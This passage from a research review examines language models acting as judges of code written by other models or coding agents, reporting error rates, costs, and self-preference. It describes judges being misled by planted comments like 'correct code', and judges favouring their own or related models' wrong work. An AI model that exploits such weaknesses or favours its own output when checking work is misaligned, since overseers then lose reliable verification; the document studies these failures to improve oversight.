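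The same experiment offers some evidence, this time on code, that judges do worse when the worker is stronger. Twelve of the judges averaged 79.5% on solutions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 62.1% on solutions from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is better at contest programming. However, the two sets of problems differed, and Gemini's may have been harder.

Judges also responded to features that have no effect on what a program does. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, changed only such features in correct and incorrect contest programs. When they put the comment "correct code" at the top of incorrect Python programs, the share recognised as wrong fell from 83.5% to 58.1% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 63.1% to 51.0% for GPT-4o. Comments that described the wrong task made judges stricter, and GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs dropped from 86.5% to 59.8%.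 Adding several unused functions to a program made Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient.

Larger models were no less vulnerable. Misleading task descriptions changed GPT-4o's accuracy by an average of 20.8 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 16.1. Asking the judge to write test cases first only partly reduced these effects. This matters for fresh-session review because the worker's comments stay in the code. If a worker has written "handles all username validators" above a function that handles only one, the judge will still read that claim. Moon and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, so the effect may be much larger or smaller today.

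### Twelve judges on hardware code

Among the newer tests, *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) comes closest to a worker's real mistakes. It contains 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. In each pair, one module passed a simulation and the other failed it. Of the failing modules, 97 were failed attempts by code-writing models, and engineers had put faults into the other 17 by hand. Twelve judges read the modules one at a time and could not simulate them.

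Eleven of the twelve missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but false rejection ranged from 2% to 59%. A selection shows how little the false-acceptance rate says about most of these judges:

| Judge | False acceptance | False rejection | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% | 0.86 |
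| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 0.33 |

GPT-4.1 missed fewer faults than Claude Haiku 5.5, but mainly because it rejected most of what it saw. Such a judge can reject a faulty module without finding the fault. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module with a faulty reset, but they blamed legal syntax and never mentioned the reset. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty modules but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. A worker that received the other objections would have tried to repair the wrong thing.

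Mahmud also found that reasoning helped only if it came before the verdict. The standard prompt asked for the verdict first and a reason afterwards. Accuracy rose by 11 to 16 points for three of the weaker judges when they were asked to trace the circuit and give their reasons first, mostly because they made fewer false rejections. When they traced the circuit after the verdict, their accuracy did not improve. In 15 answers under the standard prompt, the judge gave a verdict and then reasoned to the opposite conclusion.

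This may help explain why asking for explanations did so much harm in Jin and Chen's experiment, where the longest prompt required a yes or no first. The judge then had to justify a verdict it had reached without working through the code. Most current models reason before they write their answer, so the order probably matters less for them. In Mahmud's test, models that already reasoned at length changed little.

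### The least capable model that can do the job

For short programs with clear requirements, a judge can be small and cheap. Claude Haiku 5.5 was as accurate as any model in Mahmud's test, and turning on extended thinking did not change its accuracy. The six models in Farrag's replication caught about 99% of the buggy programs between them. A larger or more expensive model could hardly improve on that figure, so any advantage would have to come from rejecting fewer correct programs.

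There is some evidence of such an advantage. With the explain-and-fix prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the programs labelled correct, compared with 18.6% for Haiku. Qwen 3.7 Plus rejected 9.4%, compared with 18.4% for Qwen 3.8 Flash. But Farrag based these comparisons on labels from before the final corrections, when many programs with real defects were still labelled correct, so some of the cheaper models' extra rejections may have been justified.

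Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, found that four much smaller models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, could not judge code reliably without training for the task. Training on about 19,500 programs, each labelled by its test results, brought them close to GPT-4.1-mini, which recognised 77% of the wrong programs and 84% of the correct ones (a J of 0.61). That is well short of the best current judges, but the small models can run on a consumer graphics card. The code they judged came from other models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, so the study does not show whether they can judge a strong worker's code.

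Parameter count is a poor guide to whether a model is capable enough to judge code. Llama 3.3 70B did badly on hardware code, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B outperformed 70-billion-parameter judges on contest problems. A team choosing a cheap judge would do better to look for a recent model that reasons before it answers, and then measure how often it rejects code the team knows is correct.

### Why these scores flatter the judge

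Nearly all the buggy programs in Farrag's test contain a planted bug, usually a small change to working code. Such bugs are easier to catch than the ones models make themselves. For 42 of the hardware designs, Mahmud had both a model's real failure and a version with a single planted change. The twelve judges missed the real fault in 28 of 504 verdicts and the planted one in 9 of 504. The correct modules were the same in both comparisons, and the judges rejected them about equally often.

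GPT-4-turbo showed a larger difference in the earlier experiment by Crupi and colleagues. It accepted half of the wrong Java functions that models had written, but when the researchers planted bugs in correct functions it had accepted, it rejected at least 88% of the altered versions. It also rejected 21% of the Java functions after harmless rewrites, so it may have rejected some of the buggy versions only because the code looked odd.

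Even the real hardware failures came from Qwen2.5-Coder, an old model much weaker than the best judges in the test. A capable agent would have fixed many of those faults before submitting its code. The tests therefore don't show whether a judge can reliably check an agent stronger than itself. Some judges may also have seen the answers, because most of the hardware designs come from a public benchmark whose solutions could be in their training data.

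A short exercise also puts everything the judge needs on one page, so the judge never has to search for something like Django's second validator. Claude Haiku 5.5, which did very well on the hardware modules, accepted about half of the wrong Django patches in the experiment by Shen and colleagues.

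## Tests of judges on agents' changes to real projects, by model strength and price

Shen and colleagues ran their Django experiment in November 2026 with three Claude models that differ widely in price. They used 90 patches that coding agents had written for issues in SWE-bench Verified. All 90 had passed the benchmark's own tests, but by stricter standards 55 were wrong and 35 were correct.

Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each judged every patch at low, medium and high effort, for a total of 810 reviews. All three could run code. Haiku produced about five times as much reasoning at high effort as at low effort, and its median number of tool calls (such as opening a file or running a command) per review rose from 3 to 7.5.

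| Judge and effort | False acceptance | False rejection | Youden's J | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.27 | $0.0441 |
| Opus, medium | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 | $0.0946 |
| Opus, high | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.49 | $0.1202 |
| Sonnet, low | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.29 | $0.0232 |
| Sonnet, medium | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.31 | $0.0272 |
| Sonnet, high | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.42 | $0.0470 |
| Haiku, low | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.16 | $0.0023 |
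| Haiku, medium | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.16 | $0.0037 |
| Haiku, high | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.38 | $0.0078 |

Every model accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low effort. Opus caught 13 wrong patches at high effort that it had accepted at low effort, and accepted only one that it had caught at low effort. The corresponding figures were 16 and 1 for Haiku, and 12 and 3 for Sonnet, whose difference fell just short of the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Even at the best of the nine settings, the judge accepted 45% of the wrong patches.

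Opus improved almost entirely between low and medium effort, and its medium and high verdicts differed on only 3 of the 55 wrong patches. At high effort, Sonnet caught six more wrong patches than at medium and Haiku caught seven more. Haiku also rejected fewer correct patches at high effort. Medium is the default for both Opus and Haiku, but on these patches it suited only Opus.

Opus skipped its reasoning entirely in 18 of its 90 low-effort reviews. It accepted the patch in all 18, and six of those patches were wrong. Repeating a high-effort review is unlikely to help much, since none of the verdicts changed when 20 of these Opus reviews were repeated.

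### What it costs to catch one more wrong patch

The price of an extra catch is the added cost of all the reviews divided by the number of extra wrong patches caught. Opus caught 11 more wrong patches at medium effort than at low effort. The 90 reviews cost $4.55 more in total, or about five cents per review, so each extra catch cost $0.41.

This sample had an unusually high share of wrong patches. Among all the agent-written Django patches that passed the original tests, about one in six fails the stricter ones. A judge would have to review 3.7 times as many patches from that full set to encounter the same number of wrong ones, so each catch would cost 3.7 times as much. The last column below includes this adjustment.

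| Change of setting | Extra wrong patches caught, of 55 | Change in correct patches rejected, of 35 | Price per extra catch in the experiment | Price if one patch in six is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, low to medium | 8 | +5 | $0.016 | $0.06 |
| Haiku, medium to high | 7 | −3 | $0.053 | $0.19 |
| Sonnet, low to medium | 3 | +1 | $0.12 | $0.44 |
| Sonnet, medium to high | 6 | 0 | $0.30 | $1.10 |
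| Opus, low to medium | 11 | 0 | $0.41 | $1.50 |
| Opus, medium to high | 1 | 0 | $2.30 | $8.40 |
| Haiku at high to Opus at medium | 2 | −2 | $3.91 | $14 |

The bottom row matters most to a team choosing between a cheap judge and an expensive one, but it is also the least certain. Haiku at high effort and Opus at medium effort caught the same 22 wrong patches. Haiku alone caught another 5 and Opus alone another 7, a difference that could easily be chance. Opus costs twelve times as much per review, and the experiment was too small to show whether it is the better judge.

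The two models caught similar numbers of wrong patches, but not all the same ones. Rejecting every patch that either model rejected would have caught 34 of the 55 wrong patches, at about $0.10 a review. Opus at high effort caught 30, at $0.12 a review. But combining the two models might also have rejected as many as six of the 35 correct patches, while Opus alone rejected two.

These sums are all small. Fourteen dollars is less than most teams pay for half an hour of a programmer's time, and tracking down a wrong patch that has reached users can easily take longer than that. No available setting caught the rest of the wrong patches, which is a bigger problem than the price. The patch being judged explained 56% of the variation in catches, while the choice of model and effort explained 5%.

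### Many of the missed faults are open to dispute

Strict tests can check for behavior that the bug report doesn't require, so Shen and colleagues had Opus 5.5 read each report and decide whether it required what the failing test checks. Of the 55 wrong patches, Opus decided that the report required the tested behavior for only 6, didn't require it for 32, and was unclear for 14. The other three failed no test, and the researchers had found their faults by reading. As a judge at high effort, Opus accepted 1 of the 6 patches whose reports required the tested behavior and 17 of the 32 whose reports didn't.

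Without those 32 patches, false acceptance at high effort falls to 0.35 for Opus, 0.39 for Sonnet and 0.48 for Haiku. That leaves only 23 wrong patches, too few to show that high effort beats low effort for any of the three models. The judges' true false acceptance rates may therefore be considerably lower than the headline figures. But Opus made this classification after the results were in, and no person checked it. A model that shares the judge's blind spots could treat the judge's real mistakes as excusable.

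The judges' written reviews support the milder reading. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the judge described the same defect that the stricter test checks for, but decided that it did not matter enough to reject the patch. A gate that uses only the verdict discards this information, so a team would need to read the comments on accepted patches to see it.

The rejections were mostly well founded too. Of the 205 rejections of wrong patches, 146 named the defect that the tests check for. Nearly all the rejections included a concrete demonstration, such as an input and its output. Of the 27 false rejections, 18 pointed to a real defect that the official fix also has. Language models also did all of this sorting, and no human checked it.

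Opus was probably trained on many of the official fixes. Given only the text of the bug report, it reproduced 67% of the lines changed in the fix that were not in the report. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it could reproduce in full, compared with 31% for the other issues. It may have compared the patch with the fix it had seen in training and missed small differences, or those issues may be harder to judge. On private code, a judge would not have seen the fixes in training, so its error rates could be higher or lower.

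The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance only for Opus. They chose the tests for Sonnet and Haiku after seeing the data, and ran those two models three days later. All the patches come from one Python project. Shen and one co-author also work on Trust My Bot, so they have a stake in review gates, although their results give little support for using one.

### Ten judges on larger changes

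Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, got far worse results from a wider range of models. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, contains 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. A worker handles each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it left after the previous one. Hidden tests check whether the work is correct, but the worker never sees the results. Ten models completed 66% to 84% of the individual requests but on average only 51% of the chains, because unnoticed mistakes stayed in the code and later requests built on them.

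To find out whether a judge could catch those mistakes, the researchers collected 109 wrong implementations from each of the ten workers and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same worker. All ten models judged all 2,180 implementations. Each judge worked in a fresh container and wasn't told which model wrote the code. It could write and run tests, had up to 60 model calls to reach a verdict, and could abstain. The verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

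The table lists seven of the ten judges. A judge told a pair apart if it rejected the wrong implementation and accepted the correct one.

| Judge | False acceptance | False rejection | Youden's J | Pairs told apart | Chains completed as worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 18.8% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 9.7% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 6.5% | 52% |
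| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 4.8% | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 6.7% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 12.9% | 45% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 8.6% | 53% |

Seven of the ten judges were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Among the Claude models, the ranking by skill as a worker matched the ranking by skill as a judge. That pattern did not hold across companies or within the GPT family, where GPT-6 Astra is a better worker than GPT-5.6 but no better as a judge.

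Being able to run code helped these judges little, because their tests checked the wrong things. The tests ran and exercised the code in 94% to 98% of reviews, and counting only those reviews changed no error rate by more than two points. Even the best judge wrote tests that the correct implementation passed and the wrong one failed for only 12.8% of pairs. In a related experiment, four models wrote test suites from the specification alone, and the project developers' own correct code passed only 30% to 56% of the suites.

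Judges were also more lenient with their own work, although they weren't told which model had written it. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations and 37% to 52% of other models'. They rejected 14% to 34% of their own correct implementations and 45% to 61% of other models'. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong implementations and 75% of other models'. One possible reason is that a judge interprets an unclear specification the same way as a worker running the same model, so it accepts the worker's interpretation whether or not it is correct.

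### Why Opus did so much worse here than on Django

Opus 5.5 judged code in both experiments. It rejected correct code about equally often in each, but its false-acceptance rate was 0.47 at medium effort on the Django patches and 0.77 in BOBA-Bench.

The median official change in BOBA-Bench alters 73 lines, compared with 7 in SWE-bench Verified, and the median specification is more than three times as long. A judge therefore has more requirements to check and more places where one might fail.

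Some of the faults also lie outside the current request. In one chain, based on the Python library Cleo, the eighth request asked for decorators (labels that a programmer puts above a function) that register the function as a command. Two of them had to work when used alone. The ninth request asked for the decorators to work when stacked on one function. GPT-5.6 made stacking work, but those two decorators no longer registered anything when used alone. The ninth request's test passed, but two tests from the eighth failed. A judge that knew only the ninth request would have had little reason to object. About a quarter of all the failures the researchers recorded in the workers' runs involved only this sort of damage to earlier behaviour.

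Disputed labels may have inflated the error rates here too. Language models wrote the specifications from the developers' tests. Models from three families then checked that each specification covered what the tests require, but nobody has reviewed the specifications by hand. For one specification in five, neither of two strong models had produced a correct solution from it in up to 16 attempts. Some implementations counted as wrong may be reasonable readings of an incomplete specification.

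The workers may also be part of the explanation, because the wrong code in BOBA-Bench came from ten recent models. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured how judges' errors change with the worker. Li took patches for 250 issues in SWE-bench Verified from 35 versions of one coding agent, most of which used different underlying models. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol judged each patch, seeing only the patch and the issue. The judges accepted more of the failed patches from stronger workers, even on the same issue. In a follow-up with eight versions of another agent, the rank correlation between the worker's success rate and the judges' false acceptance rate was 0.94, and J fell as the workers improved. Earlier studies found the same tendency with mathematics answers.

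This makes old measurements of a judge unreliable after a worker upgrade. A team that knows its judge's error rates can estimate how much of a worker's output is correct from the share that the judge accepts:

$$\text{share correct} = \frac{\text{share accepted} - \text{false-acceptance rate}}{J}$$

Suppose the judge accepts 47% of wrong patches and 94% of correct ones, so that J is 0.47. The team then installs a new worker that is right 80% of the time but makes subtler mistakes. The judge now accepts 57% of the wrong patches, and 86.6% of all patches. If the team still uses the old rates, the formula gives 84% correct instead of 80%. The acceptance rate is two points higher than it would be under the old rates, and dividing by J turns those two points into an error of about four.

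In Li's data, carrying over the old worker's rates in this way raised the average error in comparing two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Part of that increase is sampling noise, which the division also magnifies. Checking a fresh sample of the new worker's patches is safer than correcting the judge's figures.

### What a correct warning is worth, and what a false one costs

Cuadron and Gupta also measured how much a perfect gate would help. After each failed request except the last, they opened a new conversation, gave the worker the specification again and told it only that external verification had failed. The worker then had one chance to repair the code before the next request. The hidden tests triggered this failure message, so it was always correct.

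Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Repairs also raised the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke, by 3 to 9 points. The worker had to relearn its own code before it could fix it.

Opus 5.5 repaired 16.8% of its failures after one warning without details, 28.8% after up to four such warnings, and 44.5% when the warning named the failing tests. When a judge sends work back, one failing example evidently helps more than several unexplained rejections.

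Occasional false alarms had little effect on how many chains the models completed, but frequent ones removed most of the gain from warnings. On 100 of the chains, the researchers sent the same warning after every real failure and, at random, after some correct submissions. This time the worker stayed in one conversation throughout. GPT-6 Astra completed 49 chains with no warnings, 64 with only correct warnings, 64 when one correct submission in ten drew a false alarm, and 53 when half of them did. For GPT-5.6, the corresponding figures were 44, 60, 58 and 47. About 98% of the needless repairs left the code working, but at the highest false-alarm rate they used roughly a third of all model calls.

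False alarms did more harm when each repair started in a new conversation. Opus 5.5 completed 69 of the 100 chains without warnings, 76 with correct warnings, and 67 with correct warnings plus false ones on half of its correct submissions. With the false warnings, a previously passing test broke in 44 chains, compared with 28 when every warning was correct. A worker without the history of the code has no good way to tell that a warning is false, so it looks for something to change.

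The simulated gate caught every real failure, which none of the ten judges could do. Opus 5.5 would have flagged fewer than a quarter of the wrong implementations. GPT-6 Astra would have caught about 60% of them, but it rejected 58% of the correct ones, a higher false-alarm rate than any that Cuadron and Gupta simulated. They did not run the chains with real judges, but a judge with error rates like these would probably deliver only a small part of the eight-point gain.

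### Giving the judge test results

If judges fail because their tests don't check the right things, a better test should help more than a better model. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, tested this by keeping the judges the same and changing what they received. The judges were six older or smaller models, and they graded 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 at SWE-bench issues. Of these attempts, 101 were wrong, mostly because they were incomplete.

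In one Django issue, for example, a database lookup had to reject values other than true and false. The worker added a test and a check that the value was one of `(True, False)`, but Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so 1 still got through. The line looks correct to a reader, but running the code with a 1 shows the fault immediately.

The judges accepted nearly every patch when they had only the patch to read. In a small development set, Llama 3.1 8B accepted all nine incomplete patches. The researchers then gave the judges an organised but unchecked summary of the requirements, the changed code and possible omissions. This made them reject more patches, both wrong and correct. Finally, the researchers gave the judges the results of the official hidden tests. The table shows results for four of the six judges on the 122 attempts outside the development set. A judge could also answer "uncertain",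 which counts as neither accepting nor rejecting.

| Judge | Wrong rejected, unchecked summary | Correct rejected, unchecked summary | Wrong rejected, test results | Correct rejected, test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

A model with 8 billion parameters went from useless to almost perfect when it was shown the results of the official tests. This improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the same tests decided which patches counted as wrong, so the judge only had to repeat their verdict. Some judges still made mistakes. In a related set of correct patches, every false rejection the researchers examined came from a judge writing that the tests had failed when the evidence it was given showed that they had passed. If a decisive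 test exists, a simple rule that rejects any patch that fails it is free and more reliable than a model.

Teams rarely have such a test, so Guo and colleagues also had a model write one for each issue. They kept a test only if it failed on the original code, which lacked the behaviour being tested. If the test still failed after the patch, the patch was wrong 82% of the time. If it passed, the patch was correct 30% of the time, barely above the 26% rate for all patches in the set. The complete system, which left undecided cases to Llama 3.1 8B, rejected 76% of the wrong patches but also 66% of the correct ones.

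A judge that can't run the tests can still do well if it can read them. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), a judge compared agents' patches with the official fix by reading code alone, and it did well when it also had the text of the tests that the fix had to pass. Some of its remaining errors came from assuming what a function did instead of tracing it, and others came from noticing a real difference and wrongly dismissing it, much as Claude did with some of the Django patches.

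Merely telling a judge that the work is good seems to have little effect on its verdict. Farrag cites an experiment by Zhan and colleagues (2026) in which telling two judges that all tests had passed did not significantly change their verdicts. Li randomly added the worker's closing message to what the judges saw, expecting it to make them more lenient, but found no such effect.

On this evidence, the most important thing a team can give its judge is a test that settles the disputed point. Effort is second. Raising it from low to high cut false acceptance by 22 points for Opus and 27 for Haiku, while switching from Haiku to Opus at high effort cut it by only 5. Being able to run code helps mainly because it lets the judge use a good test, and most of the judges in BOBA-Bench could run code but didn't have such a test.

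A judge's strength may matter more on larger changes, partly because stronger models write better tests. In BOBA-Bench, the tests Opus 5.5 wrote distinguished the wrong implementation from the correct one in 12.8% of pairs, compared with 3.3% for Opus 4.8's tests. A team without tests that can make this distinction could reasonably pay for a strong model to write them and have a cheap judge at high effort read the changes, though none of these experiments tried that combination.

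## Experiments on models judging their own work

Suppose the model that wrote the half-finished Django patch also judges it and accepts it. The patch may be better than the alternatives. The model may favour code that resembles its own, or judge the patch less strictly because it has just presented it as finished. Or it may miss the second validator again, as it would in anyone's code. People often call all of these self-preference, but they need different remedies. For instance, judging the patch in a new conversation might make the model less lenient, but wouldn't by itself make it check for the second validator.

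The table gives an experiment that would identify each cause.

| Cause | Experiment |
|---|---|
| The model's own work really is better | Use tasks with hidden tests, and count only the verdicts on wrong code |
| Self-preference | Replace the model's wrong code with another model's equally wrong code for the same task, and see whether the judge gets stricter |
| Leniency within a conversation | Show the model the same code twice, once as its own earlier reply and once in a new conversation |
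| Inability to see the error | Put the same fault into code by another author, and see whether the judge still misses it |

In BOBA-Bench, the three GPT models were much more likely to accept their own wrong implementations than those of other models. Better work can't explain the difference, because hidden tests had already labelled the code. Nor can leniency within a conversation, because each judge worked in a fresh container. Self-preference could explain it, but so could an inability to see the error, since the requests a model gets wrong may also be the ones it finds hardest to judge.

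### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

Much of the research on this question goes back to Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), who studied news summaries in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They found that GPT-4 could recognise its own text, and that models better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more, which suggested that judges favour their own work because they recognise it. But an article has no single correct summary, and a model that wrote better summaries than its rivals would have been right to prefer them.

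*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using tasks with known answers. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The tasks were mathematics problems, general-knowledge questions and MBPP+, a set of short Python exercises with strict tests. The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders, were not told which model wrote which answer, and could declare a tie.

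Much of the self-preference was justified. On exercises where only one of the two programs was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 85% of the time when it chose its own program, Llama 3.3 70B 81%, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B only 49%. Models that wrote better code also judged code better, with a correlation of 0.90 across the eleven models.

The harm appears when the judge's own answer is wrong and the other answer is right. Chen and colleagues measured how often the judge then chooses its own:

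$$\text{harmful self-preference} = \frac{\text{cases where the judge chooses its own wrong answer over a right one}}{\text{cases where its own answer is wrong and the other is right}}$$

On the Python exercises, when a judge's own program was wrong and the other was right, each of the eleven judges still chose its own between 40% and 68% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B did so in 63% of these cases, although it chose its own program in only 31% of all comparisons. On the mathematics problems, stronger models made fewer mistakes but were more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong. Qwen2.5-72B did so 86% of the time, and Llama 3.2 3B did so 33% of the time. On code, this tendency was only weakly related to a model's ability.

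The judges in these comparisons gave a verdict without reasoning. When Chen and colleagues let five of them reason before judging, harmful self-preference on the Python exercises fell sharply.

| Judge | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Reasoning model of the same family and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 21% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 35% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48% | 33% | 16% |
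| Qwen2.5 14B | 54% | 42% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 50% | 30% | 5% |

Brief reasoning averaged between 100 and 520 tokens (word fragments), and the reasoning models used 1,200 to 1,500. The reasoning models in the last column differed in more than the length of their reasoning. They had extra training on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, and they judged their own new answers, so they also made different mistakes. The first two columns are a fairer comparison because the model and its answers stay the same. From the first column to the second, harmful self-preference fell by an average of 20 points on code and 12 on general knowledge, where reasoning can't supply a missing fact.

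### How much of the harm comes from hard questions

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the earlier research overstates harmful self-preference because it includes cases where the judge is guessing. Suppose a judge gets an exercise wrong because it doesn't understand the task, and then has to choose between its own wrong program and another model's correct one. If it can't tell which is right, it more or less guesses, and picks its own about half the time. Each of those picks counts as harmful self-preference, although the judge might have picked anyone's wrong program just as readily.

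Their correction is to repeat each comparison with another model's wrong answer in place of the judge's own:

$$\text{excess} = P(\text{judge chooses its own wrong answer}) - P(\text{judge chooses another model's wrong answer})$$

The correct answer on the other side stays the same in both comparisons. Only the excess counts as self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this to the tasks and judges that Chen and colleagues used, and to three other studies. They recorded the probability the judge gave each choice instead of counting its final choices, so their starting figures for the Python exercises differ from Chen's. The table shows six of the eleven judges.

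| Judge | Probability of choosing its own wrong program | Excess over another model's wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 25.8% | 10.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.7% | 9.0 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 41.0% | 8.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.8% | 6.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 15.3% | 0.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.1% | −0.4 points |

The correction reduced the average measured bias on code across all eleven judges from 32.7 points to 4.4. The remaining bias was statistically significant for seven judges, and the three largest values all belonged to models with at least 27 billion parameters. Across the four studies, covering 16 models and more than 37,000 comparisons, the correction removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference. In about half of the experiments, the remainder was too small to distinguish from chance.

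No self-preference remained for the summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had studied. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points *less* likely to choose their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior summaries. However, this result depends on another model, GPT-5, to judge which summaries were inferior.

The correction is imperfect because two wrong programs can be wrong in different ways. If the other model's program is more obviously broken, the judge will reject it more often, and the excess will look too large. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only wrong answers that matched the judge's own. The results were similar but noisier.

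Self-judging can be unsafe even when a model favors its own work only slightly. Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong programs a 38.7% chance of being chosen over a correct one, and would have given another model's wrong programs about a 30% chance. For a team deciding whether to merge the code, the 38.7% matters more than the nine-point difference due to authorship.

A judge that reasons first will choose fewer wrong programs, whoever wrote them, so harmful self-preference will fall even if the judge is no more impartial. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their correction to judges that reasoned first, the benefit of reasoning was inconsistent, and some Qwen models favoured their own answers more.

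Evidence on current models is open to the same objection. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. That could be self-preference, or the models may be unable to recognise work of a standard they can't produce. Telling these explanations apart would require testing whether the models also prefer another model's mediocre output to the better human work.

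### Marking programs one test at a time

A judge used as a gate has to check a single program against a list of requirements, rather than choose between two programs. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied this kind of grading in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, where the judge answers yes or no to one criterion at a time. For code, they used 177 recent contest problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and turned each of the 5,685 hidden tests into a criterion. The judge had to say whether a program met each criterion, and they checked its answer by running the test. Twelve models wrote programs, and each model judged all of them, including its own.

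For each pair of judge and author, Pombal and colleagues took the tests that the author's programs failed and calculated the share that the judge marked as passed. This overestimation rate, $O(\text{judge}, \text{author})$, is a false-acceptance rate for single tests. Their self-preference ratio compares the judge's rate on its own programs with its average rate on those of unrelated models:

$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{O(\text{judge}, \text{judge})}{\text{average of } O(\text{judge}, \text{author}) \text{ over authors from other model families}}$$

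A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient with its own programs and those of unrelated models. Eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Self-preference ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67% | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.3 |
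| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 had a very high ratio, but it was also the most accurate judge. A ratio can be high because the judge rarely makes mistakes on other models' code. A hypothetical judge that wrongly passes 1% of other models' failed tests and 20% of its own has a ratio of 20. Another that wrongly passes 50% and 60% has a ratio of only 1.2, but it is three times as likely as the first to pass its own broken code. The ratio measures favouritism, so a team choosing a judge also needs the error rates.

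Except for the two OpenAI models, these ratios are fairly close to what Roytburg and colleagues found. In their experiment, a judge chose its own wrong program 38.7% of the time and another model's about 30% of the time, a ratio of roughly 1.3.

One possible explanation is that GPT-5 writes better programs than the others, so its rare failures are subtler. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately the twelve judges had marked them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three groups that contained its failures, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was between 1.3 and 2.8 in all four groups. GPT-oss-120B's fell to 1.1 among the programs hardest to judge, so difficulty may explain much of its result. This check can't rule out that GPT-5 has particular trouble with its own errors. If it misread a problem when writing the program, it may well misread it again when judging,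 while the other eleven judges read it correctly.

A judge can also be lenient with programs written by a related model. GPT-5 was 12 times as lenient with programs by GPT-oss-120B, a smaller OpenAI model, as with those by unrelated models. GPT-oss-120B was nine times as lenient with GPT-5's programs, and more lenient with them than with its own. This leniency must come from something the two models share, such as their style or their misunderstandings.

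Pombal and colleagues found that models favored their own answers more when choosing between answers than when marking them one criterion at a time. They tested this on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". If the same holds for code, a model that chooses between its own attempt and another model's is more likely to be biased than one that only accepts or rejects an attempt. More reasoning didn't reduce self-preference on IFEval. GPT-5's self-preference ratio was 1.7 at low effort and 1.6 at high effort, with wide margins of error, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 1.6 at every reasoning level but 1.0 at its default setting.

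### Length, familiarity and self-recognition

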